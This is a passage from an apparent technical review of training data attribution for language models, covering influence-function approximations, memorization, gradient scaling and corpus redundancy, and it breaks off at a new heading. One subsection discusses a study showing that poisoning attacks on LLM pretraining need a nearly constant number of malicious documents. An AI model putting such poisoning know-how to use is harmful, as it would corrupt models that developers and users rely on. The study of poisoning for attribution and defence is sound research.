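The share due to ignoring links between layers roughly tripled between one layer and eight, and those links became much stronger with depth. The other shares show no steady trend. This result is worrying because large language models often have many dozens of layers, but there are reasons not to extrapolate it directly. Hong and colleagues studied plain networks 16 units wide, without the attention or the shortcut connections between layers that transformers have. They also cite theoretical work finding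 that, in networks with one hidden layer, links between blocks of the Hessian become negligible as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the same might hold for it, but nobody has extended that theory to deep networks.

The amount of training matters too. Replacing the Hessian with G accounted for 72% of the drop in LDS after 10 passes over the data, but 5% after 1,000. Hong and colleagues expect this substitution to be more accurate in very wide networks, so in a wide but undertrained language model, width and undertraining would have opposite effects on its accuracy.

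Sindlinger and colleagues found that using some form of curvature improved attribution in language model pretraining. Of three gradient methods, K-FAC was the best at finding sentences with each of four grammatical properties, TrackStar was the best on facts, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest on both. Eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve the results, although in the digit classifiers omitting it accounted for a quarter to nearly half of the lost LDS. A possible reason is that Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients before applying K-FAC, which may have removed the detail that the correction restores.

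### How far researchers have checked EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on six tasks. Five used small networks and covered two regression problems, two sets of small greyscale images, and CIFAR-10. The sixth used an 810-million-parameter language model and five queries. On every task, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF better than plain gradient products did and about as well as LiSSA, which took far longer.

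The 810-million-parameter model is the largest language model on which they compared EK-FAC's scores with an independent ground truth. Their 52-billion-parameter model is 64 times larger, and their conclusions about more abstract generalization in large models depend on scores they could not check this way. The ground truth was also approximate, because they estimated the PBRF with many training steps and could not be sure of reaching its minimum. They did not retrain the language model, so the comparison leaves out the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated attention as fixed.

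### Getting closer to the exact answer

More compute can reduce the solver error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC's answer and improves it step by step. Each step multiplies the current answer by G (plus damping), compares the result with the original gradient, and uses EK-FAC to convert the difference into a correction. Suppose the true curvature is 8, EK-FAC's estimate is 10 and the gradient is 8. The correct answer is then 8/8 = 1, but EK-FAC gives 8/10 = 0.8. Multiplying 0.8 by the true curvature gives 6.4, which is 1.6 below the gradient, so the correction is 1.6/10 = 0.16 and the new answer is 0.96. The next step gives 0.992.

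The real problems in the experiments usually took fewer than 200 steps. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. On a ResNet-9 image classifier, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, which makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers. Much of EK-FAC's inaccuracy there must therefore come from its approximate curvature rather than the influence formula. The gain could well be smaller on transformers. The largest language model tested was GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

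In a further experiment on two image datasets, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the scores to directions of high curvature, and the LDS dropped markedly. Much of the useful information is therefore in nearly flat directions, which heavy damping suppresses and some projections discard.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids approximating the Hessian by treating the entire training run as one long calculation and differentiating the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. The REPLAY algorithm works backwards through the run, reconstructing earlier states of the model as it needs them. This gives the exact derivative for a run with that initialization and data order. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes MAGIC's predictions of the effects of removing data as nearly perfect.

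MAGIC succeeds partly because its target is easier. It predicts a retraining with the same seed, where only the data changes, while EK-FAC and ASTRA predict the average outcome over random seeds. But MAGIC's accuracy also shows that a linear formula, which adds up the effects of individual examples, can predict retraining well, at least in the models tested. The other methods' low scores are therefore not an unavoidable result of using such a formula.

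MAGIC takes too much compute to use on frontier models. A run of T steps takes T + T log T steps to differentiate, and each query needs its own derivative. If the logarithm is to base 2, a run of 100,000 steps takes about 1.8 million steps to differentiate, so explaining one output would use many times the compute of training. The training run must also be smooth, which means that small changes in the data weights change the final model only slightly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe, so the method may not work on a model whose developers did not choose the recipe with attribution in mind.

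### Which errors should grow

The evidence points in different directions for different errors, and most of it comes from very small networks.

| Source of error | Likely change in larger models | Largest model with a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization | smaller with width | 810 million parameters, combined with EK-FAC's errors |
| Ignoring links between layers | larger with depth | digit classifier with 8 layers |
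| Kronecker structure of A and S | unknown | 810 million parameters, combined with linearization |
| Splitting A and S to save memory | larger if more splits are needed | 810 million parameters |
| Projection to a fixed size | larger | 8 billion parameters, without retraining |
| Damping | unknown | two-layer transformer |
| Non-convergence | persists if training stops early | two-layer transformer |
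| Warm start | unknown | two-layer transformer |

Projection is the only entry with a measured trend across language models of different sizes. It is also the easiest to correct, since a developer with enough memory can keep more dimensions. The measurements at 810 million parameters come from a single model, so they can't show a trend, and the predictions about width and depth come from classifiers at least thousands of times smaller. LoGra's LDS stays nearly steady up to 1.38 billion parameters, but it is too low to show whether LoGra's combined error grows.

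The part of the error due to approximate curvature could be measured on much larger models, because measuring it requires no retraining. Hong and colleagues multiply a gradient by the approximate inverse Hessian and then by the true Hessian, and measure how far the result is from the original gradient. The second multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradient calculations on the same data. Repeating this test on models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would show whether EK-FAC's curvature approximation gets worse with scale, but it would not measure the three gaps between the PBRF and retraining.

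## Does greater memorization make attribution easier or harder?

Larger models memorize more of their training text. This changes both the effects that an attribution method estimates and the gradients it uses to estimate them, and the two changes may affect accuracy in opposite directions.

Memorization can mean two things here. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. For example, a model might complete "My phone number is" with the number that follows those words in its training data. This is verbatim memorization. Counterfactual memorization is the difference a passage makes to the model's prediction of that same passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*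 (2026) restates the usual definition:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

The averages cover random subsets of the data and random training runs. Counterfactual memorization is therefore an averaged leave-one-out effect in which the query is the training example itself. Researchers also call it self-influence. Measuring it requires retraining, whereas a test for verbatim memorization requires only the finished model and the text. The two kinds of memorization can differ greatly. For example, a model may recite a software licence that appears a thousand times in its training data, but removing one copy would have almost no effect on its ability to do so.

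### Growth with model size and duplication

Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters, given the start of a training passage, would reproduce the next 50 tokens. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. To see how many passages a model could complete just because they were predictable, the researchers also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. On a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the share rose more slowly, from 4% for the smallest GPT-Neo model to 7% for the largest.

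Repetition affects memorization at least as much as model size does. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 reproduced the next 50 tokens of a training passage in 0.2% of attempts if the passage occurred once in the training data, 0.9% if it occurred two to nine times, and 2.8% if it occurred ten times or more. At these rates, passages that occurred once made up 9% of the prompts but only about 1% of the successful reproductions, a rough figure because it depends on 86 prompts.

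Memorization still increases with size in newer models, but size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has memorized. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Within each family, the memorization rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, but rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between families. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which they attribute to its larger training corpus. Larger models also memorized text that was rarer in the corpus, and more of what they memorized was ordinary prose instead of code or other formulaic text.

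In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) account more carefully for text that a model could predict without having memorized it. They measured the probabilities OLMo 2 gave to 50-token continuations from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from similar passages dating from after its training cutoff. They set a threshold that few of the newer passages exceeded, then subtracted the share of newer passages above it from the share of training passages above it.

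| Newer passages above the threshold | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |

Memorization grows by about half between 7 and 32 billion parameters at the looser threshold, but the difference between the two larger models is well within sampling error at the stricter one.

### Predicting what a larger model will memorize

If a small model memorized the same passages as a large one, it could at least identify the outputs for which memorization matters. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested for this overlap in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, using the Pythia models, which all saw the same data in the same order. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They used each smaller model to predict what the 12-billion-parameter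 model had memorized. Precision is the share of the small model's memorized sequences that the large model also memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the small model also memorized. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of sequences each model memorized relative to the largest model.

| Small model | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorized, relative to 12B |
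|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 60% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

Biderman and colleagues conclude that small models cannot reliably predict what a large model will memorize. The last column shows that this is because small models memorize much less text. The 70-million-parameter model memorized only 21% as many sequences as the largest, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.21, and it reached 0.197. The largest model also memorized nearly all the text that the small models did.

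This evidence concerns single sequences, unlike the close agreement between small and large models across whole datasets, and it limits how well a small model can serve as a proxy. The 1.4-billion-parameter model failed to memorize 45% of the passages that the largest model had, so its attribution scores are unlikely to explain why the largest model recites them. Those passages are probably not a random sample, because Carlini and colleagues found that the sequences memorized by every GPT-Neo model were mostly unconventional text such as code, or highly duplicated text such as licences.

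The result held when Biderman and colleagues required 64 matching tokens and when they used models trained on deduplicated data. The smallest model's recall fell to 0.140 in the first test and was 0.218 in the second. Partly trained copies of the large model did little better. The fully trained 12-billion-parameter model reproduced some sequences from about the first sixth of its training, but it had memorized only half of them by the end of that sixth. So even when a model recites a passage it saw early, later training may have contributed.

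Later work has not solved the problem of predicting which individual sequences a large model will memorize. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that memorization in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model was predictable from the 410-million-parameter one, but it compared profiles, which average over many sequences. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, still lists prediction for individual sequences as an open problem.

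A less strict measure of memorization might help. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that, after 10,000 training steps, a Pythia model already predicted over 80% of the tokens in sequences it later memorized, almost twice the share for control text. Small models might likewise show partial signs of memorization that an all-or-nothing test misses, but the experiment tracked a model through its own training and did not use one model to predict memorization in another.

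### Few sources, large effects

Greater memorization could make attribution easier because a memorized output may depend on very few documents. Removing one of them would then have a large effect, which is easier to distinguish from the variation between random seeds, and an attribution method would only have to find a handful of examples.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how training on one record changes a model's loss on another. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 formed 100 groups of five, each containing an original and four copies, each with one token of the answer changed. For every pair of records, they compared the loss on one record between models trained with the other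 record and models trained without it.

| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap of generated and true answer (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The argument holds for unique records. The record itself had by far the largest influence, and if the loss is an average per token, a reduction of 1.41 makes each correct token about four times as probable. But the models rarely reproduced the answers in these records. They reproduced answers that had near-duplicates much better, and the influence on those answers was spread almost evenly over the group of near-duplicates. So the outputs that look most memorized can be the ones that no single example influenced much.

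Exact duplicates make attribution harder. Suppose the loss on a passage is 3.0 for a model that never saw it and 0.10 for a model that saw ten copies, and that removing one copy raises it to 0.11. Each copy then has a leave-one-out effect of 0.01, for a total of 0.1, but removing all ten copies raises the loss by 2.9. Adding up correct scores for single documents would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of the group. Identical documents also have identical gradients in the finished model, so a method that uses those gradients gives them equal scores and cannot show which copy mattered more.

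Grouping exact copies is not enough either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes retraining a 304-million-parameter model after filtering out text it had memorized. When the filter removed only exact 50-token matches, the new model still completed 48% of the memorized sequences. With the strictest filter, which removed five-token matches, it completed under 2%. Cooper and colleagues dispute the claim in the paper's title because they count near-duplicates of a passage as having been in the training data, but on both views the sources of a recited passage extend well beyond its exact copies.

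Dagli and colleagues assume that a prediction depends on a small fraction of the corpus, and they report that influence is concentrated in a few examples on several datasets. The number of subset measurements their method needs grows with k · ln(n/k), where k is the number of influential examples and n is the size of the corpus. With 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression is about 617, and they used 1,000 subsets. With 5,000 influential examples, it is about 39,000. Heavily duplicated text could break the sparsity assumption unless the method treats each group of duplicates as one example.

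### Vanishing gradients

The case for harder attribution concerns the loss function. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). If p increases by a small amount dp, the cross-entropy falls by dp/p, while the negative log-odds falls by dp/p + dp/(1 − p), which equals dp/(p(1 − p)). The first change is 1 − p times the second. This is true whichever parameter caused the change, so

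∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

The log-odds gradient with respect to the model's output scores always has a length between 1 and √2, so the factor 1 − p drives the cross-entropy gradient towards zero as the model becomes certain. At p = 0.9 the factor is 0.1, and at p = 0.999 it is 0.001. The model would almost always get the token right in both cases, but the token's weight in the gradient is a hundred times smaller in the second.

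A token's gradient, computed on the finished model, measures how much the model could still learn from that token rather than what it learned from it during training. The gradient scales with one minus the probability the model gives the token, a factor that was 0.99 when that probability was 0.01.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two documents have 100 tokens each, and one of them states the fact in question in a single token. The log-odds gradient of that token has a product of 10 with the query gradient, and the product for every other token in both documents is 0.05. The model gives the fact token a probability of 0.999 and every other token 0.5. With cross-entropy, the document that states the fact scores 10 × 0.001 + 99 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.485, and the other scores 2.5. With log-odds, the document that states the fact scores 14.95, and the other scores 5.

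The inverse Hessian should offset part of the problem, because confident tokens also contribute little curvature. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and one parameter sets the log-odds between them. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). When no other text uses that parameter, dividing the gradient by the curvature gives 1/p, which does not vanish as p approaches 1. Damping limits this correction. With 0.01 added to the curvature, the result is 1.0 at p = 0.9 but only 0.09 at p = 0.999. TrackStar scales every document's gradient to the same length, but this does not correct the imbalance between tokens within a document.

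Yu and colleagues correct most methods by using the log-odds gradient for the training documents, leaving the curvature estimate unchanged. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients but multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, so for TRAK they remove that factor. They also tried averaging the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that irrelevant tokens could not outweigh the important ones.

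They tested the correction by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. In one dataset, with many documents per fact and distracting documents that imitated the queries, the plain gradient product found 1% of the correct documents. Log-odds gradients alone raised this to 35%, selecting the top tokens alone raised it to 30%, and using both raised it to 100%.

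Yu and colleagues' retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual statements, is stronger evidence about causes. They removed the highest-scoring documents, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. The figures are for the largest number of documents removed.

| Method | Fall in accuracy, original scores | Fall in accuracy, corrected scores |
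|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Plain gradient product | 7% | 23% |

The corrected scores for EK-FAC and the plain product also use only the top ten tokens, but that changed the result on this benchmark by at most six points, so most of the improvement comes from the log-odds gradients. EK-FAC had the best original scores, which fits the idea that curvature offsets part of the problem, but the correction still improved them.

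The derivation of the influence function holds for the loss that the model was trained on, but the log-odds gradient belongs to a different loss. The corrected scores are therefore better treated as a ranking that works well in these tests than as estimates of the leave-one-out effect. Yu and colleagues tested the correction only on single-token answers. They show that the factor 1 − p hides important documents, but their invented-fact experiments used only one size of model, so they do not show that it hides more of them in larger models.

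### Which queries become easier or harder

Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different outputs.

Memorization makes attribution easier when a model reproduces rare text. Few documents are responsible, removing them has a large effect, and a text search can often find them without gradients. Larger models memorize rarer text, so they should produce more such outputs. When a model reproduces heavily duplicated text, the sources are also easy to find, but it is more useful to measure what all the copies contributed together, because leave-one-out scores would wrongly imply that none of them mattered.

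Gradient-based attribution is harder when the model knows a fact with near certainty and states it in new words. A search for the exact output may fail, and cross-entropy gives little weight to the tokens from which the model learned the fact. The retraining results on FTRACE-TREX support the vanishing-gradient argument most directly for such queries. Paraphrases of a fact across many documents add a separate difficulty. Yu and colleagues found that most gradient methods missed more of the relevant documents as the number of paraphrases grew.

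The size of the problem in large models is less clear. In Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar ranked supporting sentences only slightly worse for facts the model got right than for facts it got wrong. Models are also far from certain to reproduce much of the text they have memorized. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% of the book is likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Their highest threshold for counting a 50-token passage from a book as memorized is a probability of 10⁻²¹, or about 0.38 per token. At that probability, the factor 1 − p is 0.62, so the problem is small. For a passage that the model recites half the time, the average probability per token is about 0.986, and the factor is 0.014.

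Validation on small models could miss this problem, because a small model predicts fewer tokens with near certainty. None of the LDS results for models from 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters separates queries by how strongly the model had memorized the answer. The average LDS could stay level while scores improved for rare, recited text and got worse for facts that the model predicts with near certainty.

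## What do larger corpora and longer training change?

Besides being larger, frontier models train on far more text and for far more steps than the small models used in validation experiments. A larger corpus tends to make one document's effect smaller and harder to measure, and a longer run gives that effect more time to fade or grow.

### Effect size and noise

Each of n training examples has an effect proportional to 1/n in the derivation of the influence function, so a corpus 100 times as large makes each effect 100 times smaller if nothing else changes. The derivation doesn't imply that the variation between training runs with different seeds shrinks as well.

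Suppose that removing a document from a corpus of 10,000 raises the loss on a query by 0.01, and that changing only the random seed makes this loss vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. If researchers train R models with the document and R without it, the difference between the average losses has a standard error of 0.02 × √(2/R). The effect is twice the standard error when R is 32. If the effect shrinks in proportion to corpus size, it would be 0.0001 in a corpus of a million documents. Reaching twice the standard error would then take 320,000 runs of each kind, because the number of runs grows with the square of the corpus size.

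Removing data in bulk, as the LDS does, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The larger the corpus, the more closely one random half resembles another. If each of n text chunks has an effect proportional to 1/n, the differences between random halves shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so λ, the ratio of seed variance to data variance, grows in proportion to n. In the GPT-2 experiment of Vary and colleagues, where λ was 0.39, a perfect method would score about 0.85. With 100 times as many text chunks and the same seed noise, λ would be 39 and a perfect method would score about 0.16.

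Real corpora may not follow this rule. Dagli and colleagues trained their largest model on nearly seven times as much text as their smallest, yet simple word matching had about the same LDS for both. If noise had grown relative to the effect of the data, the LDS should have been lower for the largest model. Either seed noise was small from the start, or the effects did not all shrink as the corpus grew. It is hard to tell which, because the retraining behind those scores is undocumented.

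### Attributing a distribution of outcomes

Because training is random, a dataset determines a distribution of possible models rather than one model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose that attribution should predict how this distribution changes when data is removed. They trained a small network many times to predict concrete strength, leaving out single training examples. The correlation between their predictions and individual retrained models was close to 0, but it approached 0.9 when they compared averages over hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models had independent seeds, so the predictions did not depend on repeating the same run.

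Noise may therefore also explain the near-zero leave-one-out correlations that Bae, Ng and colleagues found on small image classifiers. But revealing the agreement on a small dataset took hundreds of runs, and the equivalent test on a pretraining corpus would take too much compute for anyone to run.

The usual LDS also tests only the average, which is one property of the distribution of retrained models' outputs. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. On a digit classifier, they ranked random subsets of the data by their effect on the average output and by their effect on the output's variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 11% of their subsets, about as many as expected by chance.

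### When a larger corpus does not dilute the effect

Data poisoning is a counterexample to the idea that a document's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the corpus. In a poisoning attack, someone adds malicious documents to the training data to make the model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attacks needed a nearly constant number of malicious documents at every size. With proportional dilution, the largest model would have needed about 43 times as many as the smallest, because it was trained on about 43 times as much clean data.

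The influence formula can explain this. Suppose that only k of the n training documents affect some direction in parameter space, and that each has a gradient of 1 along it. The curvature is an average over all n documents, so it is k/n in that direction. Removing one of the k documents leaves a gradient of 1/n, and dividing by the curvature gives

(1/n) / (k/n) = 1/k

Corpus size cancels out, so a document's effect depends on how many other documents teach the same thing, not on how much unrelated text surrounds them. This is plausibly true of poisoned documents, because little ordinary text teaches the behaviour the attacker wants.

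Damping prevents the cancellation because it does not shrink as the corpus grows. With k = 10, the correct effect is 0.1 in a corpus of any size. With damping of 0.001, the estimate is 0.05 for 10,000 documents, which is too low by a factor of 2, and about 0.001 for a million documents, which is too low by a factor of about 100. Damping lowers the estimates less for documents that share their directions with much of the corpus, so these documents could move above the rare ones in the ranking. A validation experiment on a small corpus would barely reveal this error.

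Souly and colleagues measured the effect of adding a group of documents, not of removing such a group, and they did not test attribution methods. Their models also grew with their corpora, so the larger models' greater capacity may have offset some of the dilution. Still, the effect remains large in a large corpus for at least one kind of document that developers badly want to find.

### Many documents for one fact

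A large corpus usually states an ordinary fact many times. Removing one of those statements changes little, because paraphrases can replace one another much as exact duplicates do. If the loss on a fact is 1/k after training on k documents that state it, removing one of 5 documents raises the loss by 0.05, but removing one of 50 raises it by only 0.0004. With the same noise from random seeds, detecting the smaller effect would take about 15,000 times as many training runs.

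Yu and colleagues also used their fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3.5-4B to test how redundancy affects the scores themselves. The invented facts were 50 functions that each return a constant value. A language model described each function in 1 to 50 documents of different styles, such as tutorials and test files. The queries asked for each function's value in wording that none of the documents used. Recall is the share of a function's N documents that rank among the N highest-scoring documents. Random scores would give a recall of 0.02 at every N, or 0.01 with distractors.

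| Documents per fact | TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | EK-FAC | EK-FAC with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Much of the drop in TRAK's recall comes from compressing gradients into too few dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07, but with about 32 times as many dimensions it was still 0.51 at 50 documents per fact. A projection that is large enough for a small corpus can therefore be too small for a larger one, even if the model stays the same.

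Redundancy also hurts EK-FAC, which does not compress gradients, and the wider version of TRAK. This is probably because each document's score is small when many documents share the credit for a fact, so errors in the scores of unrelated documents can exceed it. The gradients still contain the information needed to find the correct documents, since EK-FAC found all of them at every level of redundancy once Yu and colleagues applied the log-odds correction and kept only the top ten tokens.

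The distractors are one-line statements about other functions that imitate the wording of the query. With one distractor for every genuine document, EK-FAC's recall never exceeded 0.18, and TRAK's was at most 0.01. This is partly because a distractor has about 12 tokens and a genuine document about 250, so averaging over tokens favours the distractor. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's mean recall from 0.06 to 0.44. A web-scale corpus contains many short texts that resemble a query without supporting the answer, but small test corpora may contain very few.

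Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than the number of documents per fact. With 10 documents per fact, increasing the number of facts from 25 to 100 lowered TRAK's recall from 0.32 to 0.16 but hardly changed the recall of several other methods. This is roughly what the 1/k calculation predicts. EK-FAC is a large exception. Its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

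Some of the decline could come from fewer passes over each document rather than redundancy, because Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000. The model saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only 4 times when each fact had 50. The experiment shows that redundancy can cause failures, but not how severe they are in pretraining, because the largest corpus without distractors had only 2,500 documents and about 600,000 tokens.

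Their retraining test on FTRACE-TREX shows how redundancy and noise can mislead a tester. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. Removing all 11,522 examples that annotators had marked as stating those facts lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points, while removing the same number chosen using the corrected EK-FAC scores lowered it by 46. The EK-FAC removals also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by about 14 points, so they probably included examples that teach a general pattern of answers. Models retrained on all the data with new seeds answered only about 86% of the 50 facts correctly. A tester who assumed 100% accuracy without removal would have mistaken 14 points of noise for an effect of removing data, which is more than the 9 points actually lost by removing every annotated example.

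### Does a longer run make influence easier to predict?

Most attribution methods use only the finished model. Trajectory-based methods instead follow the effect of an example through the training run. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, a small change r in the parameters becomes approximately

r(next step) = (I − η · H) · r

at the next step, where H is the Hessian at that point in training and I is the identity matrix. Each later appearance of the example adds a new contribution. Suppose η times the curvature is 0.001 in some direction. After 1,000 steps 37% of the change remains, and after 5,000 steps less than 1%. If the surface curves downward by the same amount, the change instead grows to 148 times its original size after 5,000 steps. A longer run can therefore erase the effect of an early document, or amplify it until a linear approximation no longer works.

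Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, as training continues, the effect computed along the training trajectory approaches the influence function's answer, except for a component in directions where the loss is perfectly flat. The result holds if the learning rate decreases suitably, the run converges to a local minimum, and further technical conditions are met. On the Concrete dataset, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction rose to about 0.9 late in training.

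*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, an older analysis by Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), points the other way. They compared training on the original loss with training on a slightly altered one, keeping the order of the data and other random choices the same. The two sets of parameters moved apart over time until the first-order approximation behind influence functions failed, so the predictions became less accurate as training continued. This happened in both BERT, an early language model, and ResNet image classifiers. They concluded that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps rather than of full retraining.

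The proof requires training to converge, while the fading occurs when small changes grow during training. MAGIC's accurate predictions for entire runs suggest that the fading is avoidable when the training recipe keeps small changes from growing. Frontier developers usually stop pretraining before convergence, and there is no public evidence that small changes stay small in their runs, so neither result shows what happens at frontier scale.

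In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the sources of error in trajectory-based methods. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the resulting change in loss with the predicted change. The largest error that they could correct came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients and carries part of each gradient over into later steps. The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

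| Model and data | Learning rate | Method assuming plain gradient descent | Method accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets its size at each step, and with the number of steps left in the run, over which it accumulates. On digit classifiers, the corrected method ranked examples almost perfectly near the end of training but much less accurately near the beginning. If the same holds in pretraining, scores will be least reliable for documents the model saw early in a long run.

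Llama's correlations are lower than GPT-2's, but the two experiments also used different data and training stages, so the gap does not show that accuracy falls with model size. Deng and colleagues did not test a larger model. Their target, like MAGIC's, is easier to predict than the result of ordinary retraining, because the test repeats the same run.

Their experiments on choosing training data fit this account of the error. They scored each candidate by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps ahead. On a digit classifier, the best horizon among those they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A longer horizon captures more of an example's effect but also accumulates more error, and at lower learning rates the horizon can be longer before the error outweighs the gain.

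### Scores that depend on when training stops

Longer training may also change which documents matter. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scoring each training example by how much its update reduced the squared distance between the current parameters and the final ones. Suppose an update moves a model's only parameter from 4 to 5. If the final value is 10, the squared distance falls from 36 to 25, so the example scores 11. If training had instead stopped when the parameter was 3, the squared distance would have risen from 1 to 4, and the same update would have scored −3.

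In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, literary text contributed relatively more early in training and scientific and technical text relatively more later. The scores depended strongly on the end point. Nishida and colleagues recomputed them as if training had stopped at earlier checkpoints and compared the rankings with those for the full run of 143,000 steps:

| Assumed end of training | Spearman correlation with final ranking | Overlap of the top 5% |
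|---|---|---|
| 30,000 steps | −0.55 | 6% |
| 70,000 steps | −0.17 | 32% |
| 120,000 steps | 0.57 | 68% |
| 140,000 steps | 0.997 | 97% |

Model size affected the timing. Late in training, scientific and technical text became less common among the lowest contributors for models with 410 million parameters or more, but more common for the two smallest models. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may pass through similar phases more slowly. The shifts were also weaker in the larger models. If contributions to behaviour follow the same pattern, a proxy trained for the same number of steps as its target could still be at a different stage, and would then give high scores to different kinds of text than the target would.

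That condition matters because distance between parameters does not measure behaviour. When Nishida and colleagues scored examples by their effect on the loss for particular kinds of text, they did not consistently find the same shift from literature to science. Their scores also assume plain gradient descent, but the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimizer. Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch makes attribution much worse.

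## Does more abstract generalization in large models undermine small-scale validation?

Small-scale validation could also fail because large models learn from their training data differently. Suppose a small model's outputs depend mostly on training text with similar wording, and a large model's on text with similar themes. Testing an attribution method on the small model would then show only that the method can find text with similar wording.

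### From shared words to shared themes

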